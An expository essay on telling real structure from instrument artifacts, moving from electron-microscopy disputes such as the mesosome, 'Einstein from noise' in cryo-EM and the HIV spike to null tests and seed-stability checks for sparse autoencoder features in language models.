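In *Deciding on the Data* (Bechtel, 1995), the philosopher William Bechtel examines how biologists decided whether to trust electron microscopes. He observes that scientists mostly worry about whether a result is informative about nature or a product of the procedure. He finds that cell biologists judged this mainly by whether a technique gave definite results, whether different procedures agreed, and whether the results fitted the theories then emerging.

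This seems right as a description, but the first criterion gave the wrong answer in both cases considered here. Golgi's net was real although it looked vague and appeared unreliably, and the mesosome, which was sharp and reproducible, was an artifact. For years the mesosome met the other two criteria as well. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* recounts that Palade checked his discovery of ribosomes, the particles that make protein, with two fixatives. He was right about ribosomes, but mesosomes would have passed the same check, since they appeared with both osmium and glutaraldehyde.

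Bechtel's *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that charges of artifact are mostly made against new techniques and fade as scientists come to take those techniques for granted. This can happen without anyone learning how the technique works. His example is the Golgi stain, which neuroscientists still use to trace nerve cells because they have other ways to check what it shows.

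In 1949 Palade and Claude had a plausible mechanism for how the Golgi apparatus could be an artifact, a lookalike structure, and evidence that its shape changed with the preparation. Critics of the mesosome eventually had the same kinds of evidence, but their case was stronger because they also had sections of frozen bacteria, prepared without the suspect chemicals. These sections would very probably have shown a mesosome if there had been one, and they did not. No comparable test of the Golgi apparatus was possible in 1949. The light microscope could not resolve membranes 8–10 nanometres thick, and failing to see the structure in fresh cells meant little because even nuclei could be invisible there.

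Biologists faced the same problem again in 1984, when Saraste and Kuismanen described a compartment between the endoplasmic reticulum and the Golgi apparatus. They had found it by cooling infected cells, which made a viral protein build up there, and other researchers asked whether the cold had created the compartment. Farquhar and Palade credit the discovery of a marker protein with reducing this doubt, because it let researchers recognise the compartment by its own chemistry and structure. By 1998 researchers accepted that the compartment existed but still disputed its boundaries and function.

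## Image averaging in cryo-electron microscopy: structure produced from noise

Frozen bacteria helped settle the dispute over mesosomes because no fixative had touched their membranes. But freezing can't prevent errors introduced after the pictures are taken. In single-particle cryo-electron microscopy, biologists freeze a thin film of water containing many copies of one protein, photograph it, and use software to combine thousands of pictures of single molecules into a three-dimensional map. The method works very well. *MeasureIce* gives the record resolution as just above 1.2 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), close to the distance between neighbouring atoms. But careless use of the same processing can produce a map of a protein from pictures that contain no protein.

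### Why one picture shows so little

An electron beam breaks the chemical bonds in a protein, so microscopists must limit how many electrons they use. TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual total as 40 to 70 electrons per square ångström. With so few electrons, the number reaching each pixel varies a great deal by chance. This noise hides the fine structure of the molecule.

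Averaging pictures of the same view leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by the square root of the number of pictures. If the noise in each pixel is ten times as large as the signal, averaging 100 pictures makes the two equal, and averaging 10,000 makes the signal ten times as large as the noise.

Averaging works only if the pictures line up, but the frozen molecules lie at different places and angles. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) explains that the software has to estimate five numbers for each picture, two for position and three for orientation. It compares the picture with a reference, often a rough earlier map, and chooses the position and orientation that match best. The software then combines the pictures into a new map, uses that as the next reference, and repeats this many times.

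Averaging cancels noise only if the noise did not influence how the images were aligned. In cryo-electron microscopy it does, because most of what the software compares with the reference is noise.

### A small example with nothing but noise

Short lists of random numbers show the effect more simply than pictures. The template is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A computer shifts each list until it best matches the template, moving numbers that fall off one end to the other. With this template, the best match always puts the largest number in the middle. The numbers below are invented.

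| | As recorded | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.3, −1.0, 0.6, 1.5, −0.8 | −1.0, 0.6, **1.5**, −0.8, 0.3 |
| List 2 | 1.7, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9, 0.6 | −0.9, 0.6, **1.7**, −0.4, 0.3 |
| List 3 | −0.6, 1.0, −1.4, 0.2, −0.2 | −0.2, −0.6, **1.0**, −1.4, 0.2 |
| List 4 | −0.4, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 1.2 | 0.5, −0.2, **1.2**, −0.4, −0.8 |
| Average | 0.25, −0.30, 0.00, 0.15, 0.20 | −0.40, 0.10, **1.35**, −0.75, 0.00 |

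The recorded lists have nothing special in the middle, where they average exactly zero. After alignment the average there is 1.35.

Using more lists makes the false peak clearer. The noise at the other positions shrinks towards zero, but the peak settles at the expected size of the largest of five random numbers, which is about 1.16σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The peak is higher in longer lists because the computer has more numbers to choose from. For a list of d numbers, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, show that its size approaches

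σ√(2 ln d)

as d becomes very large. (They prove this for templates that, like a spike, have their detail spread evenly over coarse and fine scales.) The formula runs a little high for short lists. For 100 numbers it gives 3.0σ, and the exact figure is 2.5σ. If someone averages 1,000 such lists, the leftover noise is about 0.03σ, so the false peak is about 80 times higher than the noise around it.

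Other templates have the same effect. Each noise picture matches the template slightly better in some positions than in others, and the software chooses the best position. When the pictures are averaged, these slight matches add up and the rest of the noise cancels.

### Einstein from 1,000 pictures of noise

Chen and colleagues describe an early simulation in which 128 pictures of pure noise were aligned to a template of six discs, and their average strikingly resembled the discs. Maxim Shatsky and colleagues published a more memorable version in 2009 with a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reprints their figure, in which Einstein appears in the average of 1,000 pictures of white noise. Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Dubochet for work on cryo-electron microscopy, used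 the demonstration in a 2013 paper. NCCAT (2022), a US centre that trains microscopists, still teaches it.

A rough calculation shows why about a thousand pictures are enough for the portrait to appear. Suppose the portrait has 10,000 pixels and the search for the best position amounts to 100 to 10,000 independent tries. The best match has a total strength of about 2.5σ to 3.9σ. Spread over all the pixels, that is 0.025σ to 0.039σ in each, which nobody could see in a single picture. Averaging 1,000 pictures reduces the noise to about 0.032σ per pixel, roughly the same size, and people are good at spotting a face at that level.

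Balanov and colleagues also explain why the average looks like Einstein without being an exact copy. Any picture can be broken down into waves of different widths, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine where the edges and outlines go. As the number of noise pictures grows, the phases of the average converge on those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to one over the number of pictures. The magnitudes need not converge on the template's, so the contrast may be wrong while the outlines are right.

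These results assume white Gaussian noise, the simplest kind. With other kinds the phases may not converge, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average still correlates positively with the template for a very general class of zero-mean noise. The greater complexity of real noise therefore doesn't rule out the problem.

Real molecules also rotate, and each picture flattens them into two dimensions. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) studies a simplified version that includes both effects, in which each observation is a set of points whose identities are known. When the observations are pure noise, their average tends towards the template, stretched or squashed along its main directions. This false structure becomes more stable as observations are added.

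Yin and Ling also studied data containing a weak real signal. Under a mild condition on the template, the signal changes the expected average only in proportion to the square of its strength, so halving the signal cuts its effect to about a quarter. Very faint images of real molecules may therefore give nearly the same average as pure noise. This case matters more in practice than pure noise, since most laboratories would notice if they had imaged an empty grid.

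The template can also create false structure before alignment, when software searches the large photographs for patches that might contain a molecule. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that picking patches by their match to a template can do this even when the photographs are pure noise. Suppose the software accepts a patch only if its match is stronger than 3σ. About one noise patch in 740 will pass, and those patches will have an average match of about 3.3σ. Averaging them produces the template without any alignment. *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar procedure that averages only the noise pictures most like the reference. Balanov and colleagues summarise the result: whether a recognisable image appears depends on the number of pictures, their size and how many the procedure keeps.

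### The dispute over the HIV spike

In 2013 this became an argument about a published structure. HIV enters human cells using a protein called Env, which forms spikes on the virus's surface. Neutralising antibodies can attack only this part of the virus, so vaccine designers badly wanted to know its shape. Cells make Env as a single chain and then cut it into two parts, gp120 and gp41. Three copies of each make up a spike.

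Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and coworkers studied the uncut form. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) reported a map at about 11 ångströms, in which the parts formed a cage around an empty space along the central axis. Mao, Castillo-Menendez and colleagues then reported a structure at 6 ångströms, fine enough to show the helices in a protein chain, in *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2013).

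Three critics responded in the journal that had published the 6-ångström map. Henderson explained how software that picks particles with a template can turn noise into a three-dimensional map that looks meaningful, and Marin van Heel demonstrated this by applying the procedure to photographs made of random noise. The third response, *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins* (2013), came from Subramaniam, whose own laboratory was working on Env. Mao and colleagues published a reply defending their structures. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the photographs contained any information about the protein or only noise.

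Van Heel showed that noise could produce a map like this one, but did not show that it had. Like Palade and Claude's lookalikes of the Golgi apparatus, his demonstration removes most of the map's value as evidence without settling whether the structure is real.

New structures appeared within months. Alberto Bartesaghi, Subramaniam and coworkers published a map at about 6 ångströms. It showed three gp41 helices at the core of the spike, according to the abstract in Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecules. The 2012 map, by contrast, had an empty space around the axis. Dmitry Lyumkis and coworkers published a map at 5.8 ångströms, also summarised in Proteopedia. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, researchers solved the structure independently by X-ray crystallography, which works from the pattern of X-rays scattered by a whole crystal. Crystallography doesn't involve aligning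 thousands of noisy pictures, so it would be unlikely to go wrong in the way the critics had described.

The crystal and Lyumkis's map were not fully independent, since both came from an engineered, soluble spike that had been cut in the normal way. They left open the possibility that the uncut protein has a different shape, but later work makes that hard to maintain. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Conformational States of a Soluble, Uncleaved HIV-1 Envelope Trimer*, found that a stable uncut spike is compact and close in shape to the natural one. Sarkar, Bale and colleagues (2018), in *Structure of a cleavage-independent HIV Env*, found that their uncut version also had the architecture of the natural cut spike. Mao's cage was probably wrong, but that doesn't prove the photographs held no protein, because a biased reference can also distort a map made from a few faint molecules.

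### Two halves that agree for the wrong reason

Microscopists usually check a map by splitting the pictures into two halves, making a map from each, and comparing the two maps. Fourier shell correlation (FSC) measures how well they agree at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. It is near 1 where the maps agree and near 0 where they contain only unrelated noise. The map's resolution is the level of detail at which the FSC drops below a conventional threshold, such as 0.143.

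For many years, laboratories aligned all the pictures to one reference and divided them into two sets only at the end. Suppose someone aligns 1,000 noise lists of 100 numbers to one template, then splits them into two sets of 500. The average of each set has a peak of about 2.5σ in the same place, because both sets were aligned to the same template, and the two averages have a correlation of about 0.97. The halves contain completely different noise, but they share the template, so agreement between them is pseudo-robustness. A larger data set doesn't help, just as adding methods didn't help in the earlier calculation with a shared fault.

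Chen and colleagues explain that repeated refinement makes this worse. Some noise gets into the first map by chance, and the software shifts the pictures slightly to fit it. The next map contains more of the same noise, and eventually the false detail becomes permanent. They call this overfitting. Nikolaus Grigorieff showed that when the pictures are noisy enough, no procedure can avoid overfitting if both halves of the data are aligned to the same reference.

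The remedy, which microscopists call the gold standard, is to separate the halves at the start, refine each against its own reference, and compare them only when both are finished. Each half will still fit some of its own noise, but there's no reason for the two to fit the same noise, so false fine detail no longer raises the FSC.

Chen and colleagues say that the remedy, keeping the two halves of the data separate, had been known for at least 12 years without being widely adopted, and give two reasons. Researchers feared that a map made from half the pictures would be less accurate, and overfitting makes a result look better than it is, which impresses colleagues, referees and funding bodies. The fear about accuracy turned out to be mostly unfounded. Sjors Scheres and Shaoxia Chen found that keeping the halves separate did not lower the resolution.

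Separate halves can still share sources of error. If both references start from the same wrong model, both maps may keep its coarse shape. If software picked all the particles with one template, both halves carry that template's imprint. The mask researchers use to blank out the area around the molecule can also create false agreement if its edge is too sharp, because both maps then contain the same edge.

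### Replacing the fine detail with noise

Chen and colleagues proposed a test for overfitting. They made a copy of the images in which they replaced all detail finer than a chosen level with noise, either by using noise from an empty area beside each particle or by randomizing the phases of the high-frequency components. They then processed both sets in the same way. The altered set has no real fine detail, so if the maps made from its two halves agree at that level of detail, the processing must have produced the agreement. This is a null test, which runs a method on something known to lack the structure sought. Researchers have since used the same idea on neural networks.

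The result can also correct the original figure. If FSC_t is the correlation from the original pictures and FSC_n the one from the altered copy, the part due to real structure is

FSC_true = (FSC_t − FSC_n) / (1 − FSC_n).

For example, if the original halves correlate at 0.5 and the altered ones at 0.2, the true correlation is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.38.

They tried the test on beta-galactosidase, a bacterial enzyme whose structure was already known from crystallography. They first used 6,733 particles photographed on film and made a copy of the images with all detail finer than 17 ångströms replaced by noise. When the software aligned the particles using detail down to 7 ångströms, the altered copy showed false agreement at detail finer than 17 ångströms. When it used only detail coarser than 17 ångströms, the false agreement disappeared and the real structure came out just as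 well. With 43,758 particles from a better detector, one program that used a common reference for both halves of the data gave a resolution of 6.3 ångströms, which the correction for overfitting changed to 7.0. Another program that kept the halves separate showed no overfitting.

The film result suggests another precaution, keeping some of the data out of the alignment. Chen and colleagues cite a map of the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase that reached 8.7 ångströms even though the alignment used no detail finer than 15 ångströms. The detail between 15 and 8.7 ångströms can't have come from fitting noise, because the alignment didn't use it. Biologists trust very sharp maps for the same reason. If the reference was a blur and the map shows a protein's individual side chains in the places expected from its chemistry, the reference can't have supplied them.

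Noise substitution does not check the starting model, as Chen and colleagues point out. It can also miss bias from particle picking. Software may pick noise patches because their fine detail happens to match a detailed template. Replacing that detail after picking removes the false match from the altered copy but not from the original, so the difference between them would look like real structure. Chen and colleagues avoided this by picking their particles by hand.

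### Tilting the specimen

A different test is needed to check whether the pictures contain the molecule at all and whether the map has roughly the right shape. Rosenthal and Henderson described one in which the microscopist photographs the same particles twice, tilting the specimen by a known angle in between. The software then uses the map to work out each particle's orientation in the two photographs. If the particles are real and the map is right, the two orientations should differ by the tilt angle. Rosenthal and Henderson introduced the procedure to tell a structure from its mirror image, which isn't possible with a single set of pictures.

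Noise would almost never pass this test, because randomly assigned orientations would put a pair within 10 degrees of the correct relationship only about once in 3,500 tries. Real programs tend to favour certain orientations, so chance agreement would be somewhat more common, but it should not produce a tight cluster at the right angle. Chen and colleagues found such a cluster for beta-galactosidase.

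The tilt is an intervention, like Hacking's injection into a cell. The reference map contains no information about the tilt angle, so a biased reference can't easily produce the correct angle, even though both photographs are compared with the same map. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the map's fine detail is correct, because a map that is correct only in outline may orient the particles well enough to pass.

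## Sparse autoencoder features in language models: random networks and repeated training runs

Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, also use software to extract structure from data that nobody can read directly. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's internal numbers as a list of features that people can often describe in words. Several groups have checked whether these features belong to the network or are artifacts of the tool, using two kinds of test familiar from microscopy. They ran the tool on untrained networks, and they repeated the analysis to see whether the same features reappeared.

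### From activations to features

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in research, each list has 768 numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things.

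One explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network may represent far more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list, and adding up the patterns of the few features that apply to a given token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

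where x is the list of activations, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from many examples of x. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature in a large set:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W and b contain numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

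‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ, that grows with the total strength of the active features. A popular variant called TopK has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Some features respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, others to Hebrew script. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages activate it. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

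### How training can create features

The sparsity penalty can favour features that the network does not have. Suppose a network has two features whose directions are at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned both directions can reconstruct them perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the two features often occur together, training will tend to favour the combined one.

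*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related distortion in a toy model with known features. When one feature tended to occur with four others, the autoencoder mixed some of it into all four. When it tended not to occur with them, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount. The autoencoder did not mix the features when they were uncorrelated.

The encoder's design matters too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Projecting Assumptions* that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". They show that a ReLU autoencoder can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all the others. A TopK autoencoder separates concepts by angle and uses the same number of active features for every token, although some concepts need more than others. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

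An autoencoder may reconstruct activations accurately but divide them up differently from the network, much as osmium tetroxide preserved bacterial membrane in the wrong shape. Unlike a fixative, an autoencoder doesn't alter what it is applied to, so researchers can run a differently designed one on exactly the same activations.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A null test for a sparse autoencoder needs a network that has learned nothing, such as one of the same design filled with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. They compared five versions of each network. In the table, a token's embedding is the list of numbers that the network starts from when that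 token appears.

| Version | What is random | What the activations can still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | The text and everything the network learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that convert tokens to and from activations | The text and learned word similarities |
| Randomised, embeddings included | All weights | The text, because each token keeps one fixed embedding |
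| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | The text, for the same reason |
| Control | The embedding, drawn afresh each time a token appears | Almost nothing about the text |

Heap and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used only that description to judge whether words in other passages had been marked correctly.

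In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. The randomised networks scored lower in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that Trenton Bricken and coworkers found in 2023 that the scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

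This is a different failure from the one that produced Einstein's portrait from noise. The control is the version closest to pure noise, and there the procedure mostly failed to produce features that a description could capture. The randomised networks were still processing real text, and Heap and colleagues suggest that they pass its structure along. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

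Wx = (WD)z

This is also a sparse sum, with the same strengths and new directions, so an autoencoder that could recover z before the layer may be able to recover it afterwards. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in a toy version with three sparse features represented in two dimensions, the output of a small random network still looked like a sparse sum. Random networks may also add some sparsity. When Heap and colleagues gave a random network inputs without sparse structure, an autoencoder could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as those from sparse inputs. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

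The features fit the idea that the structure comes from the text. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight network responded to the word "trainers", whether the passage was about staff at a tennis club, medical simulators or Asics shoes. This feature is not an artifact of the autoencoder, because the network's activations do contain a direction for that word, but the network did not learn it. Similarly, Skaer's comparison of platelets showed that the dots were in the slice, but not whether they came from the living cell.

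Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but in the randomised ones it stayed low. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The spread is a rough measure of abstraction, but it separates trained from randomised networks better than the average scores, which were similar. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

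### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotions because the researchers had not corrected for running many statistical tests. The paper lists other interpretability methods that give plausible explanations for random networks, including maps of which parts of an input mattered and probes (small classifiers trained to read a property from activations).

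It also gives its own example, using 300 film-review sentences and a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. Some components of the activations correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether a review was positive. At that level, 200 tests on noise would give about ten false positives.

Correcting for the number of tests removes errors like these. But Heap's randomised networks scored well above chance, so no such correction would remove their results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a trained network with a randomised one instead of with chance. It adds that researchers can choose what to randomise according to the question. For example, randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters to a finding, and using a half-trained copy tests whether the finding depends on later training.

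A null test of this kind addresses only some errors. A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well, in which case more data of the same kind would not show which is right. The paper takes a pragmatic view, citing van Fraassen, and treats an explanation as a useful model for predicting and controlling a network, without claiming that it is the one true account.

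Another simple null test is to shuffle the answers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, tested a method that predicts human judgements about words from a model's embeddings. On one data set, the method scored 0.25 with the real judgements and still scored 0.10 with shuffled ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the instrument. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three handicapped versions. One had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed random throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, which fixed at random what each feature responded to, apart from a threshold. In the third, each direction could move, but only while its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (The cosine of two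 directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

The version with limited movement came close to ordinary autoencoders on every measure. In one design it captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for full training, and in another its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well on a test of editing the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they say this is a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders.

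That version is less random than it sounds. In this model, a direction is a list of 2,304 numbers, and two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any target. These autoencoders could therefore learn a lot, which may partly explain their good results.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test. They captured only 58–60% of the variation, so reconstruction does distinguish them from trained autoencoders. But on a test of how well the best single feature predicts a property of the text, such as its sentiment, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained autoencoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance, the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

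Heap and colleagues found a similar weakness in the interpretability scores. A very small autoencoder scored about the same as the standard one, even though it reconstructed the activations much worse. Because the scores hardly change when either the network or the autoencoder gets much worse, similar scores for random and trained networks are weak evidence that their features are alike.

### Changing only the random seed

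Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the model, text and text order the same. Autoencoders list their features in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of two runs one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

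Two training runs of an autoencoder with about 32,000 features on the 160-million-weight Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap fell as the number of features increased and rose with longer training.

These figures are far above chance, though they disappointed researchers who hoped that autoencoders would list *the* features of a network. Activations in this Pythia model have 768 numbers, so a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 32,000 others. Real activations favour some directions, which would raise this cosine, but random matches would still seldom reach 0.7. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

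Some of the features that failed to reappear were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored about 0.87. Its closest match in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer, often foreign, words. But on average, features that appeared in more runs had better scores.

### Are the missing features real but undersampled?

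A feature like the one for Supreme Court citations might be real but missing from most runs because the autoencoder has room for only some of the network's features. If each run drew its features at random from the same list, a 42% overlap would imply that the list was about 2.4 times as long as the set found by one run. Extra runs would soon find the rest, since the chance that a feature from one run was missing from all of eight others would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%.

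Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one, so the simplest undersampling explanation is wrong. Each run could still be sampling from a very long list of features, many of which any one run is unlikely to find. The features that activated least often were also the least likely to reappear, which fits this explanation, but training also has fewer examples of rare features to learn from.

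In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied 96 runs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had any feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

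The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features activate less than half as often. This still harmed the reconstruction much less than removing the stable features did. Descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned spelling patterns, such as words containing "cran". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions and 11% of those for stable features.

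But taken together, the unstable features of one run occupied nearly the same part of the space of activations as those of another, so they were not just noise. This can happen if several of a network's features lie in one plane, because each run may describe the plane with different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different but equally correct pairs of axes.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 more lying in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the features that autoencoders found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane can therefore cause this kind of instability, though the experiment doesn't show that one causes it in GPT-2. If one does, the plane is real but the particular features found in it are artifacts of the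 training run. Similarly, chemical fixation gave real membrane stacks in plant cells a false pattern.

The same team also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score well. Comparing repeated runs therefore revealed a difference that the interpretability scores could miss. The drop is slightly surprising if random networks preserve a direction for each word, since those directions should reappear across runs. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the autoencoder had only 16,384 features, so different runs may have learned features for different words.

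### Making runs agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency. They measured the average cosine between paired features from separate runs and reached about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations. This average doesn't measure the share of features that match. It would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% had no good match, with a cosine of 0.45.

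They also cite a theorem about when runs must agree. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k features, and no two different combinations of k features give the same sum. Given enough suitable examples, only one dictionary (set of feature directions) can reconstruct the data perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its features, so two runs that both do so must agree. If two runs disagree, either training stopped short of the best solution or the activations are not built as the theorem assumes.

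The theorem is hard to apply directly because it needs a very large number of examples. For Song and colleagues' toy test, with 16 features and three active at a time, its formula gives about 940,000 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice, since TopK recovered the toy features almost perfectly (0.97) from 50,000 examples.

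An autoencoder can also gain consistency while losing accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but captured only 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, against 89% for TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active features. The team avoided most of this loss by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from there. The pooled set was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. However, choosing features that reappear across runs will raise agreement between runs whether or not the features are correct. Van Fraassen made the same objection to microscopists who keep only the details their instruments share.

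*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how an autoencoder finds feature strengths. An ordinary encoder calculates them in one step, and errors in that step may push different runs towards different features. ConSDL, the paper's method, instead searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. Across two language models and two image models, the average cosine between runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. All four models were small, and Choi and colleagues have not shown that the gains carry over to models with billions of weights.

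In artificial data with known features, designs that agreed more from run to run also tended to recover more of the true features (a correlation of 0.90). Choi and colleagues say that agreement still does not prove recovery. For example, in their experiment on an image model, leaving out the step that discourages duplicate features raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then duplicates.

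*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half the features stay the same across random seeds, though broader groups of related features may be more stable. It recommends publishing a measure of stability with every autoencoder. This would help readers discount features that appear by chance in a single run, but a feature can also be stable because every run has the same bias. In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov, the runs shared the model, the text, the order of the text and the assumption that activations are sparse sums. If the sparsity penalty favours merging two features that occur together, it will do so with any seed. Similarly, the Ryter–Kellenberger procedure gave reproducible images of mesosomes, although these were artifacts of preparation.

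Choi and colleagues' image models show how two designs can each give consistent results that differ from the other's. ReLU and TopK autoencoders each had a feature for golden retrievers, which barely changed when the number of features was four times as large. In ConSDL, the larger set had six related features in its place, for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. The network might use the general feature, the detailed ones or neither. Finding out would take a different kind of method or an intervention in the network itself, because training more autoencoders of either design would probably just reproduce that design's results.

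## Checking language-model features with other methods, planted answers and interventions

Researchers can test whether a feature is real without training more autoencoders. They can compare what different methods find in the same network, try a method on a network whose features they already know, change the feature and watch what the network does, or work out how the method could have created it. Microscopists used all of these checks in disputes over artifacts.

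### Methods that read the same activations

Comparing methods in interpretability is like Skaer's test on platelets, in which an electron beam and a fluorescent dye showed the same dots. The usual methods are sparse autoencoders, linear probes and, more recently, tools that translate activations into English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model, the describer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, and the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A sparse autoencoder works similarly but uses a list of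 feature strengths instead of text.

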